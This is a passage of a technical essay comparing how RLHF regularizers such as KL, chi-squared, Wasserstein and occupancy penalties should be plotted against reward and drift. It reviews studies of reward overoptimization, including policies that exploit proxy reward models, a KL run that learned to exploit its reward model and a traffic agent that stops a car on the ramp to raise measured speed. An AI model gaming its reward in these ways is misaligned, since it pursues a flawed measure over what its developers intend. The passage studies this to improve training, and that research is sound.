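Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

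Each optimum in the example depends on a response only through its proxy reward, so this line determines the average gold reward of both methods. When the methods are matched on reverse KL, the reverse-KL method leads on both rewards, but the slope makes its lead smaller in gold reward. With equal variances, a proxy lead of 0.028 becomes a gold lead of 0.014. In this case, the objection to the axis also holds for gold reward.

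For real reward models, the relationship is not quite a straight line. If it were, gold reward could never fall as proxy reward rises, but Gao and colleagues observed that it does. They attribute this mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where high scores stop tracking quality. That resembles the rows with an overrated C, which suit a penalty that avoids extreme ratios. However, an experimenter cannot tell from a fall late in training whether the line already bends enough at a moderate KL to change the ranking.

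### Experiments with KL penalties

Gao and colleagues also ran the most direct test. They trained a policy with PPO under several strengths of KL penalty, including none. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward, as expected from the three-line proof. Gold reward depended just on how far the policy had drifted, and the penalty only made gold reward level off earlier, much like early stopping.

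The extra proxy reward was therefore error, as far as the experiment could measure. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues left it out of all their other experiments. They also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO itself keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which slows drift from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

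The experiment compared a KL penalty with early stopping, not with another divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that early stopping based on KL is a form of KL regularization. It adds that the penalized runs' higher proxy reward means they learned a different policy. Two policies can therefore have equal KL and equal gold reward but behave differently.

Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. This is hard to reconcile with the wider gap between proxy and gold reward that Gao and colleagues found. Given their warning, different hyperparameters could explain the disagreement.

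Two 2026 papers come close to repeating the experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy generates pairs of responses during training and a judge model picks the better one. They used a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to Reddit votes on stories for the gold judgments, which they converted into Elo ratings. They varied β from 0.1 to 0.002.

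The peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest penalty to 1,122 at the weakest, and the KL recorded at those peaks rose from 0.061 to 0.887. A single rising curve would produce this pattern, and so would separate curves for each β, so the sweep cannot show whether the penalty changes gold reward at a fixed KL. The KL values are also unreliable, since an earlier step in the analysis smoothed them and left some negative. Raychev and colleagues say that the plot does not establish a precise KL-constrained frontier.

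The other paper found a change in training that did move the gold frontier. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the preference data and scored the results. Some runs had a fixed KL penalty. In others, they regularly replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy, which is called a reference reset. Plotted against KL from the initial model, the runs with resets earned more gold reward than the runs with a fixed penalty of any strength they tried.

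This counts against the objection. After the first reset, the penalty in these runs no longer measures drift from the initial model, yet they beat the method that penalized exactly the quantity on the axis. But the evidence comes from one model on one task, and reference resets need many more gradient steps.

Ackermann and colleagues' other results cannot be placed on this axis because they do not compare models at matched KL. On the same summarization task, resets raised the final win rate for three of four models, including from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for the smallest Pythia model, but lowered it from 82.5 to 82.0 percent for the fourth. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2 percent with a penalty on the size of the gradient and 52.8 percent with the KL penalty.

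### Why training weakens the guarantee

If training reached the exact optimum, reference resets should not have beaten a fixed penalty. The first round would end at a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), and the second, with that policy as its reference, at one proportional to π_ref·exp(2r/β). After i rounds the result would be the same as with a fixed penalty of β/i, so resets would only reach policies that a weaker fixed penalty also reaches. The gap that Ackermann and colleagues measured must come from the training process. They attribute it to long training within each round, which settles in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate.

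The distance from the optimum also determines how much of the guarantee is left. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use average reward minus the KL penalty as a single score, because it measures how close a policy is to the exact optimum π*:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)].

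The term with Z is the same for every policy, so a trained policy π̂ falls short of the best possible score by ε = β·KL(π̂‖π*). Repeating the three-line proof with π̂ in place of π* gives the weaker guarantee that any policy that has drifted no further than π̂ has at most ε more proxy reward.

In the three-response example, the KL-regularized policy led by 0.028 at equal reverse KL. With β at 0.62, a KL of 0.045 nats between the trained policy and its exact optimum is enough to erase that lead. Language models spread probability over far more responses, and a gap of that size would not be unusual.

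Two experiments from before 2026 show such shortfalls. Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO and training on a fitted reward model have the same exact optimum if the policy can represent any distribution, so in theory the two should tie. But Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's frontier was higher than PPO's, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can earn more true reward than the exact optimum at the same KL, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum by at least the gap between the curves.

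*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* kept the reward and the penalty but spread each response's reward over its tokens, and this change alone gave higher reward at almost every KL. The paper also warns that a standard run can overshoot, so a rule that stops training at a target KL may trigger too early and record a policy well below the frontier.

Methods with the same penalty can also get similarly close to the optimum. The near-identical frontiers in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* match what theory predicts for two algorithms with the same KL penalty, although earlier work had tuned the default settings for PPO.

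Shortfalls are probably larger where the penalty is weak. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge within their limited computing budget. With weaker penalties, the gap between two and four passes over the data was wider. At the high-drift end of a frontier, a ranking is therefore more likely to reflect unfinished training than a difference between regularizers.

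### What a win or a loss shows

An experimenter with a gold reward model can plot both proxy and gold reward against reverse KL. Together, the two plots help separate the effects of the axis, the reward model and the training. The table compares a method that penalizes reverse KL with one that penalizes something else, assuming the differences are larger than the noise between runs.

| Higher proxy reward at equal reverse KL | Higher gold reward at equal reverse KL | Likely explanation |
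|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL method | Reverse-KL method | An accurate reward model would produce this, and another axis might reverse it |
| Reverse-KL method | Other method | The reverse-KL method's extra proxy reward is error |
| Other method | Reverse-KL method | The reverse-KL method stopped short of its optimum, and the other method gained more from error |
| Other method | Other method | The reverse-KL method stopped short of its optimum, so better training could change the ranking |

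When the reverse-KL method leads on both the gold and proxy plots, the two leads are similar if the reward model is accurate. In the example with the error on B, the gold lead is 0.146 but the proxy lead is only 0.028, so most of the gold lead comes from the reward model's error and could easily disappear with a different reward model.

These readings assume that the gold reward is independent of the proxy's mistakes. If both models make the same mistakes, those mistakes raise the gold score, and the reverse-KL method regains its built-in advantage. Raychev and colleagues' results give a reason to check this assumption. Their gold and proxy judges came from the same model family, and the gold judge had labeled the proxies' training data. In seven of eight settings, the gold judge rated policies trained with judges that answered directly above those trained with judges that reasoned first.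 When another judge compared responses from two of those settings, it preferred the policies from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

A gold win for the chi-squared method at equal reverse KL is less likely to depend on the choice of axis. Suppose the experimenter keeps the same reverse-KL policy but matches on chi-squared instead. If both policies are exact optima, the new chi-squared policy will have drifted further in KL, 0.693 nats instead of 0.486 in the example. Otherwise each policy would need a higher proxy reward than the other, which is impossible. As long as the chi-squared method's gold reward is still rising, its lead grows, from 0.119 to 0.190 when C is worthless. A gold win for the reverse-KL method is less secure, because the same change gives the chi-squared method more room to improve.

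## Each method's own divergence as the axis

A reverse-KL axis favors methods that penalize reverse KL, so an obvious remedy is to plot each method against the divergence it penalized in training. For example, a chi-squared method would be plotted against chi-squared divergence and a total-variation method against total variation. Every method would then be favored in the same way on proxy reward, and the plot would also show how much reward each method achieves under the constraint its designers chose.

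These methods would share a horizontal axis but not a unit. The trained policy in the two-response example has a reverse KL of 0.311 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.000. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each policy from an even mixture of the two, is 0.063. If three methods with these three penalties arrived at the same policy, the plot would show them at three different drifts. The Jensen–Shannon method would appear to reach the same reward as the reverse-KL method with about a fifth of the drift.

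Total variation is also bounded, at 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.693. A method that penalizes either one stays at the left edge of the plot however far its policy moves, while reverse-KL methods extend to 10 nats or more.

### Rescaling a divergence moves the curve

Multiplying a divergence by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the penalty unchanged. Training then produces the same policies, but their positions change on an axis that measures each method's own divergence. The table shows a reverse-KL method and a chi-squared method reaching the same three policies in the two-response example, where the average reward equals the probability of the rare response.

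| Average reward | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared ÷ 2 | Chi-squared ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.40 | 0.311 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.55 | 0.626 | 2.250 | 1.125 | 0.563 |

The reverse-KL method seems to need less drift for every reward when chi-squared has its usual definition or half that value, but the chi-squared method seems to need less when the value is quartered. On a common axis, the same rescaling would not change which method seems to need less drift, because it would move both methods' points together.

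Papers sometimes define the same divergence with constants that differ by a factor of two. Some halve chi-squared, and some omit the ½ from the standard definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) keep that ½ in *MaD-RL* and note that dropping it would double the weight of the divergence term relative to the rest of their reward. Wu and colleagues list the formula without it, so their values are twice as large for the same pair of policies.

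A more careful experimenter could choose the constants so that the divergences agree for very small changes from the reference policy. Half of chi-squared and four times the standard Jensen–Shannon divergence both match the two KL divergences in this range. No constant makes total variation match, because it grows in proportion to the change and the others grow with its square. The four normalized values differ for larger changes, and they already range from 0.226 to 0.500 for the policy that gives the rare response a probability of 0.4.

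The name of a divergence can also mislead. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists the function −ln t as reverse KL, whereas Wu and colleagues list it as forward KL. More importantly, the divergence in the method's name compares responses with above-average reward to responses with below-average reward, and training tries to separate the two groups. Plotting the method against this divergence would not show how far the trained policy has drifted from the reference policy.

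### Dual-regularized Advantage Regression

A method can also put its own penalty on the axis when everything is in nats. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start from the observation that PPO-based training ties the policy to two others. A KL penalty keeps it near the initial model, and a limit on each update keeps it near the current policy, which generated the latest batch of responses. As the current policy moves away from the initial model, fewer policies satisfy both restrictions, and some with high rewards may satisfy only one. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), combines the two restrictions in one penalty:

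β · [ α · KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t) ].

Here π_ref is the initial model, π_t is the current policy, and α sets the balance between them. DAR fine-tunes the model on its own sampled responses, giving more weight to those with a high reward and to those with a high probability under the initial model.

He and colleagues traced frontiers by varying β for DAR and for several standard reinforcement-learning methods on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. For DAR they reported what they call the α-interpolated KL (with α = 0.1, according to the appendix), because DAR regularizes towards two policies. They concluded that DAR consistently dominates the frontier, with higher rewards and less KL regularization.

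Suppose a policy is 20 nats from the initial model and 1 nat from the current policy. Its position on the axis then depends heavily on α.

| Penalty | Calculation | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| KL to the initial model only | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 | 18.1 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 | 10.5 |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 | 2.9 |
| Mixture, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |

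At α = 0.1, the policy appears at 2.9. A standard method's policy that is 5 nats from the initial model would appear farther right, although it has drifted only a quarter as far.

The distance to the current policy is probably small in practice, since He and colleagues made only four gradient updates for each batch of sampled responses. The plotted value would then be little more than a tenth of the drift from the initial model. ("α-interpolated KL" could also mean the KL to a single policy that blends the initial and current ones, which the paper uses in its theory. That value is never larger than the mixture, so it would place DAR at least as far to the left.)

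An idealized version of DAR shows how misleading this can be. He and colleagues prove that the best next policy is proportional to

π_ref^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β),

where A is the reward minus the current policy's average for the prompt. If the current policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(c·r/β), the next one has the same form, with c replaced by (1 − α)c + 1. Starting from c = 0 at the initial model, c rises towards 1/α. Exact training therefore ends at

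π_ref · exp( r/(αβ) ),

which is also the optimum for an ordinary reverse-KL penalty of strength αβ. By then the policy has stopped moving, so its distance to the current policy is zero and the mixture is exactly α times its drift. With α = 0.1, DAR and an ordinary KL penalty would produce identical policies, yet the plot would show DAR reaching every reward with a tenth of the drift.

DAR could still have a better frontier on plain KL, because actual training is not exact. He and colleagues normalize the rewards in each batch, cap the weights on responses and stop after one or two passes over the prompts. The paper's text and tables don't show whether DAR has this advantage, because they don't report its KL to the initial model alone. The published plot allows a conservative check. A policy plotted at m can be at most 10m nats from the initial model, since the other term in the mixture is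 never negative. If DAR's curve still lay above the others with its drift values multiplied by ten, DAR would also have the better frontier on plain KL, provided the other methods' rewards keep rising with drift.

The vertical axis of the frontier plots also has a weakness, because it shows proxy rewards from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the same model that supplied the training rewards.

Other results in the paper don't depend on the axis. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with the initial model's, and He and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint.

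| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87 | 80.61 | 82.94 | 78.80 |
| RLOO | 77.59 | 87.98 | 85.00 | 83.52 |
| GRPO | 83.03 | 86.93 | 85.50 | 85.15 |
| DAR | 98.27 | 93.16 | 85.84 | 92.42 |

RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that, unlike PPO, do not use a separate model to estimate expected reward. The win rates are percentages, averaged over three runs. DAR's lead is large on summarization and clear on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it is within the variation between runs. DAR also led in a second experiment with a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, averaging 82.60 percent against 76.65 for the next best method. In a third experiment, with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR's win rate over the initial model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 54.17 percent, compared with 52.25 for RLOO, and its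 responses were shorter.

These results are good evidence that DAR produces better models in these set-ups, but they don't show that it does so at equal drift. In the main experiment, DAR's penalty on distance from the initial model had a coefficient of αβ = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, compared with 0.04 for GRPO and 0.03 for RLOO. The methods scale their rewards differently, which makes these coefficients hard to compare exactly, but DAR may well have drifted further. However, the search for GRPO's coefficient went down to 0.001, so a weak penalty was also an option for GRPO.

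The paper's test of α shows why distance from the initial model still matters. Lowering α improved performance and lengthened responses, but at α = 0 the model began to exploit the reward. Its responses became needlessly long, and 8 percent lacked an end-of-response marker. Because the mixture at α = 0 doesn't include distance to the initial model, an own-penalty axis would place this policy at the far left, among the most conservative ones.

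He et al. have stronger frontier evidence for a double penalty. They added it to PPO in two variants, and both had better helpfulness frontiers than standard PPO. One variant used α = 0.9, so even if the plot shows the mixture, it understates that variant's drift by at most a tenth.

### Why chi-squared is hard to measure for whole responses

The own-divergence axis has another problem when the penalty is chi-squared: nobody can measure it reliably at the drifts that preference training usually reaches. Let u again be the ratio π/π_ref, whose average under the trained policy is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality):

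KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log u] ≤ log E_π[u] = log(1 + χ²).

Taking exponentials gives

χ² ≥ exp( KL(π‖π_ref) ) − 1.

The bound also holds after averaging over prompts. It grows very quickly.

| Reverse KL, in nats | Smallest possible chi-squared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 147 |
| 10 | 22,025 |
| 12 | 162,754 |

Drifts of this size are common: Rafailov and colleagues' PPO targets went up to 12 nats.

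The true value is usually far above the minimum, which is reached only when u is the same for every response the policy gives. If log u follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 under the trained policy, its variance must be 20 for the reference policy's probabilities to sum to 1, and chi-squared is e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million. Half of that total comes from responses with log u above 30, which make up only about one in 260,000 of the policy's responses. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include none of them, so the estimate will be much too low, and most of it may come from the single most extreme response in the sample.

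Experimenters can avoid this by computing chi-squared for each token, since a language model gives the probability of every possible next token. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, compares several divergences as token-level penalties. But the sum of the tokens' chi-squared values is not the chi-squared of the whole response. Reverse KL for a response is the sum of the expected KLs of its tokens, whereas for chi-squared the factors 1 + χ² multiply if the tokens are independent. For 100 independent tokens with a chi-squared of 0.1 each, the sum is 10, but the response's chi-squared is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,780. Anyone who plots a chi-squared method against its own divergence therefore has to state which of the two they used.

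### Checking that β works

Own divergence is useful for examining one method at a time. If training reaches the optimum, a larger β can never lead to a larger own divergence. Take β₁ < β₂, and let R₁, R₂, D₁ and D₂ be the proxy rewards and own divergences of the two optimal policies. Each policy is the best one for its own β:

1. R₁ − β₁D₁ ≥ R₂ − β₁D₂
2. R₂ − β₂D₂ ≥ R₁ − β₂D₁

Adding the two lines gives (β₂ − β₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so D₁ is at least as large as D₂. If a method's own measured divergence clearly rises with β, then either training is far from the optimum or the code applies the penalty incorrectly. This check works only with the method's own divergence, because the inequality isn't guaranteed for others.

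The check is most valuable for penalties that are hard to train with. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* estimates each f-divergence from the sampled token alone, using f(u)/u as the penalty. For total variation, this equals ½|1 − 1/u|. Total variation cannot exceed 1, but if the policy samples a token that training has made a hundred times less likely, the penalty is 49.5. The paper attributes unstable training to exploding values of this kind. On summarization, the models trained with the total-variation and forward KL penalties won 36.4 and 31.6 percent of comparisons with their starting model, compared with 84.8 percent for reverse KL. A plot of each penalty's own divergence against β would help show whether total variation and forward KL still controlled the policy. The win rates alone cannot show this, and they don't compare the penalties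 at equal drift, because the paper tuned β separately for each penalty.

### Scoring every method on every divergence

The measurements for an own-divergence plot are more useful in a table with a row per policy and a column per divergence. Readers can then compare policies within a column, where all values have the same unit. If one method drifts less than another in every column at the same gold reward, its lead does not depend on which of those divergences the reader prefers.

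Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) carried out an early version of this cross-scoring in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They defined a target distribution for each task, such as the reference model's text restricted to passages containing the word "amazing". Their algorithm, f-DPG, trains a policy to approximate the target by minimizing a chosen f-divergence from it. They trained policies on four objectives (forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon) and scored each policy on all four divergences wherever these were finite. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

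Go and colleagues found that, for a given target, one or a few objectives were best on all the divergences, with few exceptions. So an objective did not always do best on the divergence it was trained on. For example, when the task was to include a particular word, policies trained on forward KL were further from the target than all the others, even when measured by forward KL.

The policy that minimizes forward KL cannot have a higher forward KL than another policy the same model can represent, so training must have stopped short of the minimum. Go and colleagues suspect noisy training signals as the cause. The forward-KL signal depends on the ratio of the target's probability to the policy's, which can become very large for a few samples. The forward-KL version still lagged when the model could represent the target exactly, so the model's limits were not the main cause. Larger batches reduced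 the noise but did not close the gap.

The main exception was a task that rewarded positive sentiment with a KL penalty. Reverse KL was by far the best objective on its own divergence but failed to reduce the other three, while the other objectives reduced all four. Its policy also had the highest average reward, low diversity and a large KL from the initial model. Plotting only each objective's own divergence would have made the reverse-KL policy look like a clear success, but the other three divergences show how much of the target it missed.

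Go and colleagues measured these divergences from the target, so they show how well each policy fits the target, not how far it has drifted. The only drift measure they reported was reverse KL from the initial model. Their results show that a method can do worse than another on the divergence it was trained to minimize, which plotting each method against its own divergence would hide, but they don't rank preference regularizers.

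*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) applies f-DPG to reasoning with a family of divergences that includes forward KL. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the cross-scoring in 2026 with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it to choose among five correct answers in set proportions, using squared distance, forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon as the objective, and scored each of 48 runs on all four measures. With only five categories, they could estimate the policy's distribution by counting answers. Across their experiments with unequal proportions, the KL and Jensen–Shannon objectives came closer to the target than squared distance did.

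A table for preference regularizers would need the same columns, measured from π_ref. Some cells would have to stay empty, as they did for Go and colleagues when reverse KL was infinite because a target ruled out some texts entirely. For long responses, the empty cells will usually include whole-response chi-squared, but the table can give the lower bound from reverse KL instead, labeled as a bound.

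## Distances between the outputs themselves

Suppose the reference policy opens 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly" and the trained policy always does, with no other change. Reverse KL is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the same as would result from choosing the best of about 270 responses. Few readers would say the answers had changed much, but the KL is large because divergences between probabilities don't account for what responses mean.

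Total variation partly compares the outputs themselves. It is the largest difference in how often the two policies produce any given kind of response. If someone sees one response and guesses which policy wrote it, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Total variation is also easier to estimate than chi-squared, because it equals the average of max(0, 1 − π_ref/π) under the trained policy, and each term lies between 0 and 1.

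But total variation doesn't account for meaning either, and the "Certainly" policy scores 0.99 out of a possible 1. It also saturates as the policies move apart. If the log-ratio of the two policies is normally distributed, total variation is 0.68 at a reverse KL of 2 nats, 0.97 at 10 and 0.998 at 20. On a plot with total variation on the horizontal axis, many preference-trained policies would bunch together near the right edge.

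### Measuring distance with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The Wasserstein distance uses this to compare policies. It is the least average cost of turning one policy's responses into the other's:

W(π, π_ref) = min_P E_{(y,z)∼P}[ c(y, z) ].

Here P ranges over all ways of pairing the two policies' responses, and c is the distance between two responses. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* gives the example of a picture of a small cat. The reference policy would probably answer "cat", one trained policy "kitten" and another "table". Both trained policies are equally far from the reference under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the one that answers "kitten" is closer under the Wasserstein distance.

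*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a related measure of the gap between machine-written and human text. The measure embeds the texts, groups them into clusters, and compares how often each source's texts fall into each cluster.

For drift, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is more practical, because a few responses per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of its square:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)].

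The responses y and y′ come from the trained policy, z and z′ come from the reference policy, and k is a similarity score. The procedure is:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that training did not use, and an embedding model e that none of the methods trained with.
2. For each prompt, sample m responses from each policy, with m at least 2 and the same temperature and length limit for both.
3. Embed all responses and score each pair with k(a, b) = exp(−‖e(a) − e(b)‖² / 2h²). This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Set h once, for example to the median distance between reference responses, and keep it for every method.
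4. Average the scores over pairs of different trained-policy responses (A), over pairs of different reference responses (B), and over mixed pairs (C). The estimate for the prompt is A + B − 2C.
5. Average the estimates over prompts.

If A is 0.9, B is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the estimate is 0.6. The largest possible value of MMD² is 2. Pooling the responses to all prompts before step 4 would be a mistake, because a policy that gave each prompt another prompt's answer would then show no drift.

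### A changed greeting and a missing "not"

Embeddings have the opposite weakness. Suppose the reference policy answers "It is not safe to mix these cleaners" 99 percent of the time and leaves out the "not" 1 percent of the time, and the trained policy always leaves it out. The advice is now dangerous, but many embeddings would place the two sentences close together because they share a topic and almost all their words. The table compares this policy with the "Certainly" policy and with one that always refuses, where the reference refused 1 percent of the time. The similarities are assumed, and each example has only two possible responses.

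| What rises from 1 to 100 percent | Reverse KL | Total variation | Similarity of the two responses | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Certainly" | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Leaving out "not" | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Refusing to answer | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.37 |

Reverse KL and total variation have equal values for all three policies because the probabilities are the same. MMD is larger for the refusal than for the new greeting, but it is negligible for the reversed safety advice.

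Some embeddings are better at distinguishing texts that differ by a small edit. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare phrases using a model's internal representations. "Hi there" is closer to "Good morning to you", which shares no words with it, than to "Hit there", which differs by one letter. Before choosing an embedding, an experimenter can run the same kind of check on pairs of answers that differ only by a negation, a number or a name.

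### Length, diversity and perplexity

Simple summaries of the responses need no embedding and are easy to interpret. Average length is worth reporting because preference training often changes it. Jiang and colleagues say that DPO encourages a spurious link between reward and length, which makes responses wordier without making them better. The average A from step 4 already measures diversity, since it rises when a policy keeps giving similar answers.

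The reference model's perplexity on the trained policy's outputs is the exponential of the average −log π_ref per token, so it is higher when the outputs are less likely under the reference model. It can fall even as the policy drifts further from the reference, because it omits the entropy term in reverse KL, which equals the average −log π_ref over whole responses minus the trained policy's entropy. On the two-response prompt with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference policy's own responses have an average −log π_ref of 0.325 nats. A policy that always gives the common response has an average of only 0.105 nats, so on a perplexity axis it would appear closer to the reference policy than the reference policy itself.

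None of these summaries can serve as the budget on its own, because two very different policies can have the same average length, diversity or perplexity. But they are useful for explaining a gap on another axis. For example, readers should know if the method that leads at equal reverse KL also writes answers twice as long.

### Where a policy ends up in sequential tasks

In tasks with many steps, the output that matters is often the situation a policy brings about. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

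μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ],

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in occupancy. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of falling into a bad state that it can't leave, and training raises this to 2 percent. While the policy is still in the good state, the KL between its old and new action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step. But over 100 equally weighted steps, the share of time it spends in the good state falls from 63 to 43 percent. Raising the probability of a harmless action from 1 to 2 percent would produce the same KL per step without changing how much time the policy spends in each state.

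In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulator, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove more generally that, for any f-divergence between action probabilities and any scaling of it, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower gold reward than the reference policy.

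A chi-squared penalty on occupancy comes with a guarantee. If the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. For example, if r is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, gold reward must have risen by at least 0.375.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments.

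| Environment | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: cars merging onto a highway | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes |
| Pandemic: setting the level of lockdown | Leaves out some political costs | Includes them |
| Glucose: giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of insulin first | The patient's health |
| RLHF: a 1.4-billion-parameter language model | Reward model with 70 million parameters | Reward model with 8 billion parameters |
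| Gridworld: a robot watering tomatoes | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | Tomatoes actually watered |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made gold reward worse than the reference policy's in all five settings. In traffic, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, which let the highway traffic move faster while the cars behind it waited. The next table shows the median gold reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands. The occupancy columns use states and actions together.

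| Environment | Reference policy | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (same) | (same) |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Occupancy penalties did better than action penalties in all four environments where the two differ. In the glucose environment, action penalties didn't improve on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalized the occupancy of states alone, with less consistent results. In the traffic environment, the chi-squared version of this state-only penalty reached −2.18, well below both action penalties.

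The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared won in every environment when the penalty was on states and actions together, but in only two of four when the penalty was on states alone and two of five when it was on action probabilities. In RLHF, its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, but the chi-squared runs were more stable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference model, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0 and 54.0 percent of comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 11.9 to 53.8 percent because one of them had learned to exploit the reward model.

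Laidlaw and colleagues kept the environment, proxy reward and reference policy the same, but they tuned the coefficient separately for each penalty and reported the coefficient that gave the highest gold reward. They did not hold any divergence equal, so this was not a matched-budget comparison. Outside RLHF they tried 13 or 14 coefficients for KL and 7 for chi-squared, which gave KL more chances. The results show which penalty works best when someone can tune it against the gold reward, which a developer normally cannot do.

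A chi-squared penalty may be easier to tune without the gold reward. In RLHF, policies trained with it beat the reference policy at coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while those trained with a KL penalty did so only from 0.025 to 0.08.

### Why occupancy adds nothing for single responses

The RLHF row has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the task ends after one step. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so its occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times π(y|x). That probability cancels in the ratio of two occupancy measures, so any f-divergence between them is the same f-divergence between the policies, averaged over prompts.

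Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two forms of KL are also equal when each token is treated as an action and the text so far as the state, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Their token-level proof covers KL but not chi-squared.

They expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether the penalties diverge depends on how the experimenter defines a state. If the state is the full transcript, the probabilities of the tool's replies cancel as the prompts' do, and occupancy KL again contains only the policies' token probabilities. Occupancy KL becomes a different measure when the state is an outcome that many transcripts can lead to, such as the files an agent has changed.

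### Semantic distances as regularizers

Some recent methods build a semantic distance into training. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* replaces the KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. In this calculation, the distance between two tokens is the distance between their embeddings in the reference model. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximation, turns the Wasserstein distance into a penalty for each token, which PPO subtracts from the reward. Each training step takes 2.5 percent longer than with KL.

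With GPT-4 judging outputs from 2-billion-parameter models, the Wasserstein-regularized policy won 60.8 percent of comparisons with the KL-regularized one on summarization and 61.6 percent on dialogue. These comparisons don't show how far each policy drifted. According to the paper, the Wasserstein penalty tends to be more lenient than KL, so the Wasserstein policy may have won only because it drifted further.

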